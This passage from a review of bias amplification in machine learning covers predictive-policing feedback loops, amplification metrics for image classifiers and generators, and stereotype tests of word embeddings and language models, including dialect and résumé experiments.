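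Label noise can raise or lower the ratio. If one group has much noisier labels, a model trained only on that group does badly, so the gap between separate models is wide. A shared model can narrow that gap by learning from the cleaner group. But in large models with about as many features as examples, unequal noise can widen the gap under the shared model too.

Subramonian and colleagues checked the formulas on simulated data, and the measured errors matched them closely. They then coloured images of handwritten digits red or green at random and trained neural networks to tell whether a digit was below five. In the training data, they gave wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. The gap between the two separate networks grew during training, while the gap under the shared network stayed fairly small, as the theory predicted. This supports the account of label noise,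 but because the shared network reduced the gap here, the experiment does not test whether the formulas correctly predict when a realistic network will enlarge one.

The theory also assumes that the features roughly follow bell curves and that the developer knows who belongs to which group. Its simplified network cannot learn new features, whereas large generative models do, and Subramonian and colleagues accept that amplification may work differently in nonlinear networks. The developer of a language model therefore could not use the theory's figure for the size at which the ratio peaks.

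### When outputs shape the next data

All the theories so far treat the training data as fixed, but a model's outputs can affect the data used to train the next model. Predictive policing is the best-known case. Software forecasts where crime will occur, police patrol those places, and the crimes they record there are used to make the next forecast.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this for Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They fed the city's drug-crime records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor, and compared the results with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, while estimated drug use was spread much more evenly. Under the algorithm, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of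 white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. According to The Markup (2021), PredPol has answered its critics by pointing out that it does not use data on race. However, the algorithm does use the location of past crimes, which is a strong proxy for race in a segregated city.

Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As those records were added each day, the algorithm predicted a growing difference between the targeted places and the rest. The 20% was an assumption, and the national survey may not describe Oakland exactly. The study simulates what the algorithm would have done, since Oakland's police turned the software down, as Motherboard's *Minority Retort* recounts. Drug crime also suits the argument better than burglary does, because police find much of it by looking, whereas victims report most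 burglaries.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved that such a loop can run away. In their model, one officer covers two areas, and an urn holds balls of two colours, one for each area. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

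Suppose a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% in area B. An officer who patrolled in proportion to crime would spend 47.6% of days in A. If the urn starts out evenly split, an average of 47.6% of the new balls will be A's, which is the right share. But as A's share of the urn falls towards 47.6%, the officer visits A less often and finds less crime there, so A's share of new balls drops towards 45.2%. B's share of the new balls is always higher than its share of the urn, so in the long run the officer patrols only B. If the two crime rates are equal, the urn settles at a random split that depends on the balls it started with, and the officer never learns that the areas are alike.

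Crimes reported by residents enter the records whether or not an officer is there, which weakens the feedback loop between patrols and recorded crime but does not remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that officers discover from the data, and more of them in the areas police visit most. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the department would drop 90% of the discoveries made there and 10% of those made in the other. In simulations with Oakland data, where the right share of patrols for the busier of two areas was 56.7%, the uncorrected model eventually sent every patrol there, while the corrected one settled near the right share. The proof that the correction works assumes that patrols do not change the amount of crime and that officers discover it at its true rate in both areas. If officers search one area's residents more aggressively, the correction may fail.

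Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a loop that is closer to the situation of generative models. People post pictures online, some with labels they wrote and some with labels from a model, and a developer trains the next model on all of them. Each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model. Let δ be the most that training can add to the bias already in the data. Taori and Hashimoto proved that the total amplification never exceeds

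δ × (m + k) / m.

Suppose the model's outputs are off by b, and the new data contain k labels from the model and m from people. The data are then off by b × k/(m + k), and the next model adds up to δ. The bias stops growing when b = b × k/(m + k) + δ, so the limit is δ × (m + k)/m. If δ is 2 percentage points, the limit is 4 points when half of the new labels come from the model and 10 points when 80% do. There is no limit if people stop adding labels.

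The bound is useful only when δ is small. It is small for a model that has learned the probabilities well and samples from them, like the second cooking model. Some classifiers that always give their top answer also behave like samplers if they are trained until they fit every example. Such a network might memorise 70 women and 30 men among similar pictures, then answer "woman" for about 70% of new pictures of that kind. This pattern has been observed but not proved, and it limits how far the cooking calculation applies to real networks.

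Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound in three experiments. On small pictures of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs, the share of "dog" answers rose by only 0.8 points when the model supplied 80% of new labels. In photographs of activities, about 70% of the people were women, but the first model answered "woman" 90% of the time, rising to 97% after 16 rounds. With δ at 20 points, the bound was a rise of 100 points, which is too large to be a useful limit.

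The third experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences. When it sampled from the likelier words, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a rough sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable sentence, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the bound allowed. The search also produced text less toxic than the training data, and toxicity fell further over the rounds, so a loop can also reduce a trait.

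The officer in the urn model also samples, choosing areas in proportion to recorded crime, but this still produces a runaway feedback loop. This is because the forecast determines where officers look, whereas Taori and Hashimoto assume that the model affects only how pictures are labelled, not which pictures people take. Generative models may fall somewhere between the two, because they supply both the text and its subject matter, but people choose which outputs to publish. The bound also assumes that human-made data stay the same and keep arriving. Training on model-written text removes part of that protection, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such text leaves out rarer perspectives and that each round compounds the loss.

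## Experiments that measure amplification in image models

The standard example of bias amplification comes from photographs of people cooking. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model on imSitu, a collection of web photographs labelled with an activity and who or what fills each role in it, such as the cook and the tool. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training photographs of cooking, but the model labelled the cook as a man in only 16% of the new photographs it classed as cooking.

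To turn this into a score, Zhao and colleagues computed each sex's share of the people doing an activity. For men, this is

pictures with men / (pictures with men + pictures with women).

They then took whichever sex had the larger share in the training data and measured how far that share rose in the model's labels. Women's share of the cooks rose from 67% to 84%, so cooking scores 17 points. (The paper's abstract gives 33% and 68% for cooking, but those are the gaps between women's and men's shares.)

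Cooking was an unusually strong case. Amplification averaged 5 points across 212 activities, and fewer than half of them showed any. It averaged 7.2 points for activities where one sex already made up more than 70% of the people. A similar model trained on COCO, a set of photographs labelled with the everyday objects in them, averaged 3.6 points across 66 objects.

A model without errors would not amplify the skew, as in the earlier calculation for cooking, but the imSitu model made many errors. It correctly identified both the activity and a role in it only 24% of the time, and its design let it use the usual links between activities and people when a picture was unclear.

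### Base rates and directions of influence

Zhao's score can get the direction of a change in bias wrong. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, noted that COCO shows about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men are the majority even beside objects that appear disproportionately often with women. Men are 56% of the people pictured with ovens, for example, so the score counts the oven as a male object. But men are about 71% of the people in the whole dataset, so they appear with ovens less often than chance would predict. The trained model lowered their share by another 10 points, which strengthened the link between women and ovens, but the score counted this as a 10-point reduction in bias.

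The score also combines two kinds of mistake. Men made up 70% of the people with keyboards in the training data, but 83% in the model's labels. The model could have labelled keyboards that weren't there in pictures of men, or labelled women at keyboards as men. Wang and Russakovsky compared its labels with the correct ones and found that it missed keyboards in pictures of men. They also found that it labelled 78% of the people with keyboards as men when 70% were, so a better keyboard detector would not have solved the problem.

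Their replacement measures the two influences separately. For the influence of a person's group on the label, it starts from

Δ = P(model gives the label | group) − P(label is correct | group).

For the influence of the label on the group, the two change places:

Δ = P(model assigns the group | label is correct) − P(person is in the group | label is correct).

Δ keeps its sign if the group and the label occur together more often than they would by chance, meaning P(group and label) > P(group) × P(label). Otherwise, its sign is reversed. The measure is the average of these signed values over all pairs of groups and labels.

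One of Wang and Russakovsky's examples uses a dataset of 90 men and 30 women, some of whom are painting. A hypothetical model always recognises a person's sex, but labels every woman and no man as painting.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Actually painting | 30 of 90 (33%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Labelled as painting | 0 of 90 (0%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Δ | −33 points | +33 points |
| Painting in the data, compared with chance | Less often | More often |
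| Contribution to the measure | +33 points | +33 points |

The directional measure gives 33 points of amplification from sex to activity and none from activity to sex. Zhao's score is calculated only from the 50 people who are painting. Men are 60% of this group, but their share falls to zero in the model's labels, so the score is −60 points even though the model treats a tendency in the data as a rule.

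The cut-off for answering "man" can also account for much of the measured amplification. The COCO model answered "man" for 75.6% of the images, although only 71.2% showed men. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off until the two percentages matched, Zhao and colleagues' amplification score fell from 4 points to 0.1. The correction that Zhao and colleagues designed to reduce amplification only lowered the score to 2.1. Much of the COCO result therefore seems to reflect a general tendency to answer "man" rather than stronger stereotypes about particular objects.

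Chance also affects how much a network amplifies bias. Wang and Russakovsky trained three types of network five times each on celebrity photographs. The networks' ranking for accuracy stayed the same across runs, but their amplification varied too much to rank them by it. Of 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported a fairness measure without any margin of error.

### Amplifying a planted bias

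The causes of amplification are hard to isolate in ordinary photographs, where a person's sex is correlated with clothing, setting and much else. So in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) planted an artificial bias. They took small pictures of clothes, animals and objects, randomly divided the categories into a positive and a negative class, and trained networks to tell the classes apart. They also inverted the colours of some pictures, creating two groups (inverted and normal) unrelated to what the pictures showed. For example, inverting 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones made inversion a useful but unreliable clue to the class. They trained at least 20 networks for most settings and applied the directional measure from group to label.

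Networks trained on partly biased data consistently amplified the bias, and usually amplified it more when the data was more biased. Amplification disappeared when the data was unbiased, because there was nothing to amplify, and when it was completely biased, because the bias could not increase further.

Amplification varied with capacity, meaning how complex a pattern a network can learn. Small networks amplified the bias strongly, medium ones less, and the largest ones more again. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network relies on inversion because it is easy to detect, while a large one can learn the real differences between the classes and still use inversion to become more confident. Among the larger networks, amplification did rise with overconfidence, the gap between how sure a network is and how often it is right. Among the smaller ones, it fell as overconfidence rose, so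 overconfidence alone does not reliably indicate amplification.

More training data generally reduced amplification, but amplification was also low with very little data, probably because the networks then failed to learn the bias at all. Deeper and wider networks were always more accurate, but they sometimes amplified bias more. Regularisation (the penalty on large weights) had to be stronger to minimise amplification than to maximise accuracy, so a developer may have to accept slightly lower accuracy or slightly more amplification.

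Amplification changed most during training. It was strongest near the start, when the networks could recognize inversion but not yet the objects, and correctly classified mainly the pictures that fitted the planted pattern. It then declined, with a slight rise at the end. This seems to conflict with the suggestion by Subramonian and colleagues that stopping training early could help, but their theory concerns gaps in error, not how often a network assigns each label.

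The early peak suggested that amplification depends on whether the group is easier to recognise than the class. To test this, Hall and colleagues swapped the two, so that inversion became the class the networks had to detect and the object became the group. The networks then reduced the bias early in training. In another test, each example blended two pictures, one showing the class and the other marking the group. The networks reduced the bias when the class picture was clearer and amplified it when the group picture was much clearer.

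Sex is often easier to see in a photograph than a person's job or activity, which would make amplification more likely. Developers can't easily check whether this is true of their own data, because they would need to build a model that predicts sex or race, and many prefer not to. The experiments also cover only networks that label pictures, with two classes and two groups.

### Stereotypes in image generators

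A request for a picture of a nurse does not specify the nurse's sex, so there is no correct answer against which to check an image generator's pictures, and researchers have to choose another basis for comparison. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) used US labour statistics in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*. They gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by one of ten occupations, and made 100 images for each occupation. They then used CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to assign each image to the sex and race whose average photograph it most resembled.

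By this method, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% in the US workforce. Every generated nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant was a woman. For cooks and chefs, the images reversed the real pattern. US cooks are more likely to be white than US chefs, who earn nearly twice as much, but most of the generated cooks were non-white and most of the generated chefs were white. *BiasIG* (2026), a test of eight generators, argues that scarce data cannot fully explain such patterns, because a group that was merely rare in the training data should be under-represented in every context.

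Other prompts didn't mention people or tried to counter a stereotype. When Stable Diffusion was asked for a front door without a location, its images were closer to its North American doors than to its Asian or African ones 99% of the time. When asked for "a white poor person", it still mostly showed people with darker skin. OpenAI had added safeguards to its generator DALL·E, which showed a range of people in each occupation. But its picture for "a disabled woman leading a meeting" showed the disabled woman listening to someone else. Individual examples like this don't show how often such failures happen.

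The occupation figures are more reliable, but they partly depend on CLIP, which is a component of Stable Diffusion and has its own biases. Roos and colleagues also point out that labour statistics can't show whether the generator copied or amplified the bias in its training data.

### Training captions and test prompts

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, made the comparison with training data. They used four prompts for each of 62 occupations and generated 500 images per prompt. For each occupation, they also drew 500 training images from LAION whose captions mentioned it. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images, then

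amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

Women were 10% of the generated engineers and 25% of the engineers in the training images, which gives 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points. (They left out occupations where the majority switched from one sex to the other.)

The captions, however, differed from the prompts. About 60% of them specified the person's sex, and they did so more often when it was unexpected. Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women specified their sex, compared with 30% for men. A prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" leaves sex out, so it is fairer to compare the generated pictures with training pictures whose captions also leave it out. Only 10% of the engineers in those training pictures were women, the same share as in the generated ones.

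Some words also referred to different things in the captions and in the generated images. A "president" in a LAION caption might run a company or a local association, while the generator usually drew a head of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the captions closest to the prompts in wording and meaning. Finally, they used the training captions as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification |
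|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions that do not state the person's sex | 8.66 points |
| Only captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 points |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 points |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification thus came from comparing dissimilar texts. The last row understates the generator's amplification because many of the captions specified the person's sex, and the images matched it 98% of the time. For captions that did not specify sex, amplification was 2.05 points. Even with both restrictions, the excess was too large to be explained by chance for two of the four prompts.

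The correction changes the explanation of the skew, but a user who types "engineer" still gets nine men for every woman. It matters to developers because rewriting captions to resemble real prompts might help more than looking for a fault in the training procedure. A survey, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), still uses the uncorrected figures for engineers, a fall from 25% to 10% women, as its example of amplification.

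Small changes in wording also had large effects. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. In Roos and colleagues' test with lawyers, extra sampling steps kept strengthening the stereotype after they had stopped improving the pictures.

### Newer generators and the choice of baseline

Wang and Russakovsky showed how much a finding of amplification can depend on the baseline. They had a language model fill in missing pronouns and occupations, then compared the same answers with different baselines. For the influence of occupation on pronoun, amplification was 13.7 points against an equal split between "he" and "she", 3.7 points against Wikipedia (part of the model's training text), and −12.5 points against US labour statistics.

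Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, used labour statistics and an equal gender split as baselines because the training data of most commercial image generators is secret. In July 2025, he requested pictures of people in 75 occupations from 13 commercial generators. The last column below shows how much further the pictures were from an equal split than the US workforce was, averaged over the two kinds of job.

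| | Men in mostly male jobs | Men in mostly female jobs | Skew compared with US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81% | 17% | |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96% | 4% | 44% more |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 96% | 16% | 26% more |
| Imagen 4 Fast (Google) | 88% | 24% | 1% more |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64% | 37.5% | 59% less |

Gen-4 had the strongest stereotypes of the 13 models, even though 47% of its pictures overall showed men. Imagen 4 Fast scored close to zero because it exaggerated the male majority in male-dominated jobs but shrank the female majority in female-dominated ones, and the two effects offset each other. Nova Canvas came closest to an equal split between men and women, but it did not accurately reflect the US workforce.

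Contreras concludes that the generators amplify stereotypes, and for mostly male jobs they do, by an average of 12 percentage points. For mostly female jobs, the paper's own averages contradict its claim that the pictures show too few men, since men appeared in 22.5% of the pictures but held 17% of the jobs. In jobs with no strong stereotype, men appeared in 68% of the pictures. The generators therefore seem to tend to draw men in general, in addition to applying stereotypes about particular jobs. The results for individual generators are rough because each percentage is based on about 25 pictures. Contreras works for Aymara, whose software wrote the prompts and scored the pictures, and he collected the labour figures by asking four language models.

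Other studies that used labour statistics also found too many men. In *The Digital Mirror* (2025), which used Finnish statistics, DALL·E 3 showed women in 47% of its pictures of jobs that are over 90% female, and in 3% of its pictures of gender-balanced jobs. Ideogram matched the Finnish figures closely, with 98% and 48%. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) found that Midjourney, given just the name of an occupation, showed a woman for 11 of 67 occupations. US figures were available for eight of those 11, and in seven of them women's share of workers was above the average for all jobs.

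*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion using 8,000 images of 20 occupations. Men appeared in 76% of the images, and in 58% of those for occupations historically associated with women. In images from SDXL, the third generation, 31% of hair stylists were women, compared with 92% in US statistics. Gupta and Brown call such gaps amplification, but in this case SDXL reversed the workforce's skew rather than exaggerating it.

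Some of the gap may come from the software that classified the faces. It labelled 35% of the nurses from Stable Diffusion 1.5 as men, whereas Bianchi and colleagues, using CLIP and a different prompt, had found no male nurses in an early version of the same generator. One researcher checked 50 images by eye and agreed with the software on 48, but that sample is too small to settle the question. The researchers also tested GPT Image 1 on five occupations and found fewer men than in the open models (68.5% against 84.5%). However, they had chosen the five occupations on which the open models were most stereotyped, which favoured GPT Image 1.

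Researchers disagree about whether newer generators are fairer. *BiasIG* found improvement in recent base models, while Gupta and Brown found that bias rose up to SDXL and then partly fell in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Their result depends on the baseline. The average shortfall of women relative to US labour statistics fell from 27.1 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 20.4 in version 3, but the average distance from an equal split barely changed, from 28.9 to 29.1 points. Version 3 drew more women in several mostly female jobs, but it drew 98% of pilots as men, up from 80–88% in the earlier versions.

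## Experiments on bias in language models

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure associations that people may not admit to, by timing them as they sort words into paired categories. Most people sort faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) adapted the test to word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. Instead of reaction time, their version measures how close the embeddings of two words are.

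### Associations in word embeddings

The researchers used published embeddings computed from 840 billion words of web text. Each word is an arrow in a space of 300 dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures their similarity. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each flower or insect w, the test computes

s(w) = average cosine with the pleasant words − average cosine with the unpleasant words.

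The effect size is

(average s of the flowers − average s of the insects) / standard deviation of s across all the flowers and insects.

Suppose s is 0.10 for "rose", 0.02 for "daisy", 0.02 for "moth" and −0.06 for "wasp". The flowers average 0.06 and the insects −0.02, a gap of 0.08. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the four values, 0.057, gives an effect size of 1.4, out of a possible 2. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers compared it with the gaps from other ways of dividing the same words into two equal groups.

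They took their word lists from earlier psychological studies and found the same associations.

| Association tested | Effect size in people | Effect size in embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments with pleasant words, weapons with unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
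| Men's names with career, women's names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with the arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male words with science, female words with the arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The directions match in every row, but the sizes are not comparable because one column is based on people's reaction times and the other on differences between words.

Embeddings contain facts as well as prejudices. Across 50 occupations, the closeness of an occupation's name to female words correlated at 0.90 with women's share of US workers in it. This complicates attempts to remove bias, because the same distances hold both kinds of information.

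The 2016 draft of *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* concludes that any system that learns language from ordinary text will also learn the prejudices in that text. The published version dropped "necessarily" from the title. The milder wording suits the evidence better, since the draft reports tests on embeddings from only two collections of text. The tests also measured associations rather than decisions. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used names from a well-known experiment in which employers favoured résumés with European American names, but they had to assume that closeness to pleasant words corresponds to an interview invitation.

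### Judgements based on dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested decisions more directly in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. In one pair, the tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each version into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities that a model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

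The researchers also used about 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, because real applicants' posts differ in content as well as grammar. The paper's main figures combine the two sets, so they do not isolate the effect of grammar, although the researchers found similar results in each set.

The experiment tested which adjectives 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated with African American English. The adjectives came from surveys, begun in 1933, that asked Americans to choose typical traits of ethnic groups. The models' associations most resembled the 1933 answers about African Americans. For the older models, the five most strongly associated adjectives included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid".

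The models were also less likely to match speakers of African American English with any occupation, and the jobs they did match with the dialect tended to have less prestige. Cook and guard were among the jobs most associated with it, and professor and economist were among the least. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models preferred to convict 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they preferred death to a life sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. The models had to choose between two outcomes with almost no information, so these percentages show that dialect affects the choice but do not measure how much it would matter alongside real evidence.

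Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and text with random errors. Neither produced the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing does not fully explain the results.

Developers often train models on human feedback, which consists of people's judgements of which answers are better. To study the effect of this training, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which lacked it, with GPT-3.5, which had it. They measured overt prejudice by asking explicitly about African Americans, and covert prejudice by supplying only text in African American English. The table gives the average favourability of the adjectives each model most associated with the group and with the dialect, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

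| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, named in the prompt | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of the dialect, race not mentioned | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Gap | 1.37 | 2.08 |

The gap between overt and covert associations widened because the overt ones improved, while the small change in the covert ones could be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out open racism and train against it, but give models no examples that teach equal treatment of dialects. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it because GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than human feedback.

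### Bias that explicit tests miss

GPT-4 did well on tests that ask openly about groups. One set of questions leaves out the information needed to answer, such as a question about which of two unemployed people did not work hard enough. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that GPT-4 correctly declined to guess 98% of the time.

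They then tried an indirect test. They gave models two words for people, such as "girl" and "boy", and a shuffled list of other words, and asked for one of the two to be written after each. For gender and science, the score is

share of humanities words paired with "girl" + share of science words paired with "boy" − 1.

A score of 0 means an even division, 1 means a completely stereotypical one, and −1 means a complete reversal of the stereotype. In one response, GPT-4 paired five of seven humanities subjects with "girl" and five of seven sciences with "boy", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it paired "white" with all eight pleasant words and "black" with all eight unpleasant ones, though this may be partly because the colours are also used as metaphors for good and bad.

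Average scores across eight models showed 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models had all been trained on human feedback, and the larger ones tended to score higher. The test is sensitive because the instructions offer no neutral answer. It may also exaggerate bias, because a weak association can produce a high score if the model usually picks the more likely option, as in the cooking example.

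Bai and colleagues also tested whether models make stereotyped decisions. In one task, a model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then chose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. For most of the stereotypes, the models made stereotyped choices more than half the time, but the effect was weaker than in the word test.

To see whether word scores predict decisions, the researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks in one response. A one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. However, the word task may have influenced the decision that followed it, and the researchers had designed the decisions to resemble the word lists. GPT-4 was also less biased when it judged one person at a time than when it chose between two.

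Newer models can write out their reasoning before answering, and doing so changes the results for some of them. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test for the 15 stereotypes with the most consistent results.

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
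| GPT (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the clearest evidence that reasoning can lower the score, because Apsel and Jones turned reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas for GPT they compared two different models. Reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the one between the neutral word "cause" and unpleasant things. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in norms about stereotypes that some models learned in later training, but they warn that the models may simply do better on this test while remaining biased in other ways.

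### Age and gender in generated résumés

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, studied age because stereotypes about it can be checked against people's real ages. US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women, but women appear younger online. In pictures of celebrities from the film database IMDb, which records their real ages, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men.

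Guilbeault and colleagues measured the gender and age associations of 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", in GPT-2 Large, an older open model. The more strongly the model associated a category with men, the more strongly it tended to associate that category with older age, with a correlation of 0.87.

In June 2024, researchers had ChatGPT (running GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 male and 16 female names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The women in the résumés appeared to be 1.6 years younger than the men, graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.9 years less relevant experience.

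ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Scores rose with age, and each additional year added about 0.04 points more for men than for women. Over 30 years, that comes to 1.2 points, which is small but could change the order of a ranked list. Older men scored highest, but young women outscored young men.

Guilbeault and colleagues say that ChatGPT amplifies the bias. Their baseline is the workforce, though, and GPT-4o mini's training text is secret, so the model may have copied, enlarged or reduced the age gap in that text. The census lacks figures that combine age and gender for each occupation, so the researchers could compare online images with real workers only across whole industries.

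### Tracing outputs to training text

Word embeddings are directly linked to the training text because the method computes them from how often words occur near each other. But compressing these counts into a few hundred numbers also strengthens the associations, according to Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, who mention pilot work in which raw counts gave much weaker associations than embeddings. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) presents a method for tracing an embedding's bias to its sources in the text. A researcher can check such a result by deleting the suspected documents and computing the embeddings again.

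Repeating that check on a large language model would require expensive retraining, so most of the evidence is indirect. For example, one model's answers matched the tone of C4's text about Jewish and Arab people.

Another approach is to compare stages of training. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 models by having them complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which had not been tuned to follow instructions or match people's preferences, favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the tuned models did. This suggests the bias comes from the first stage of training, when models learn from large collections of text, but it does not identify which text is responsible.

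In *Gender Bias in BERT*, Jentzsch and Turan (2023) further trained seven versions of BERT, an earlier type of language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and varied the data used in this second stage of training. To measure bias, they made a male and a female version of each test review by swapping words such as "actor" and "actress", then compared the two ratings. Of the 63 resulting classifiers, 41 rated the male versions significantly more positively and 16 the female ones.

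Removing or balancing gendered words in the training reviews made little consistent difference. Jentzsch and Turan conclude that the bias probably came from the original BERT models. However, their edits left names and plots unchanged, so the reviews still contained information about gender. The original models were also trained on similar collections of books and Wikipedia articles, yet the classifiers built on them differed in which gender they favoured, so the source text alone does not determine the direction of the bias.

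The causal evidence is strong for embeddings, where we know how associations are calculated from the text, and much weaker for language models. Experiments can narrow down when in training a bias arises, but linking it to particular passages or word counts requires changing the original text and retraining the model.

### Models trained on text from other models

If a developer trains a model on another model's writing, whether bias grows depends partly on how the earlier model selected its words. Suppose that 70% of the engineers in human-written text are men and that each model learns the proportions in its training text exactly. The temperature setting described earlier then determines how that share changes from one generation of models to the next.

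| Generation | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5, trained only on the previous model's text | Temperature 0.5, with half the training text written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% men | 84% | 84% |
| Second | 70% | 97% | 92% |
| Third | 70% | 99.9% | 95% |
| Eventually | 70% | 100% | 96% |

In every column, the first model learns from human text. At temperature 1, the proportion stays at 70% on average, although chance can move it in either direction. At temperature 0.5, each generation increases the majority's share further. Adding human text limits this growth but doesn't prevent it.

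Real models do not learn proportions exactly, and developers filter generated text before using it, so the calculation illustrates a mechanism but does not predict what real models will do. Taori and Hashimoto's experiment with GPT-2 gives some evidence that how a model chooses words matters. However, it measured repetition and toxicity, not stereotypes, so it does not show that social bias grows over generations of models.

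Bias in one output can also carry over to the next without retraining. When ChatGPT scored the résumés it had written, it tended to mark women down for the younger ages and shorter careers it had given them.

Some biases may not come from the training text. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can form new ones while they try out options and learn from the results. For example, if a model assigns people from one group to a job and they succeed, it might keep choosing that group and never try others who would do as well. The patrolling officer in the urn model has the same problem.

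### Why résumé experiments disagree

Recent résumé experiments often find bias in the opposite direction from older ones. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They created 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real US job postings. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They showed each model one profile at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether to give the candidate a phone screening.

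GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. A comparable test of gender on 13 of the models gave similar results.

| Model | Advantage for White names | Advantage for men |
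|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.1 points | 1.9 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.0 point | −2.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.4 points | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

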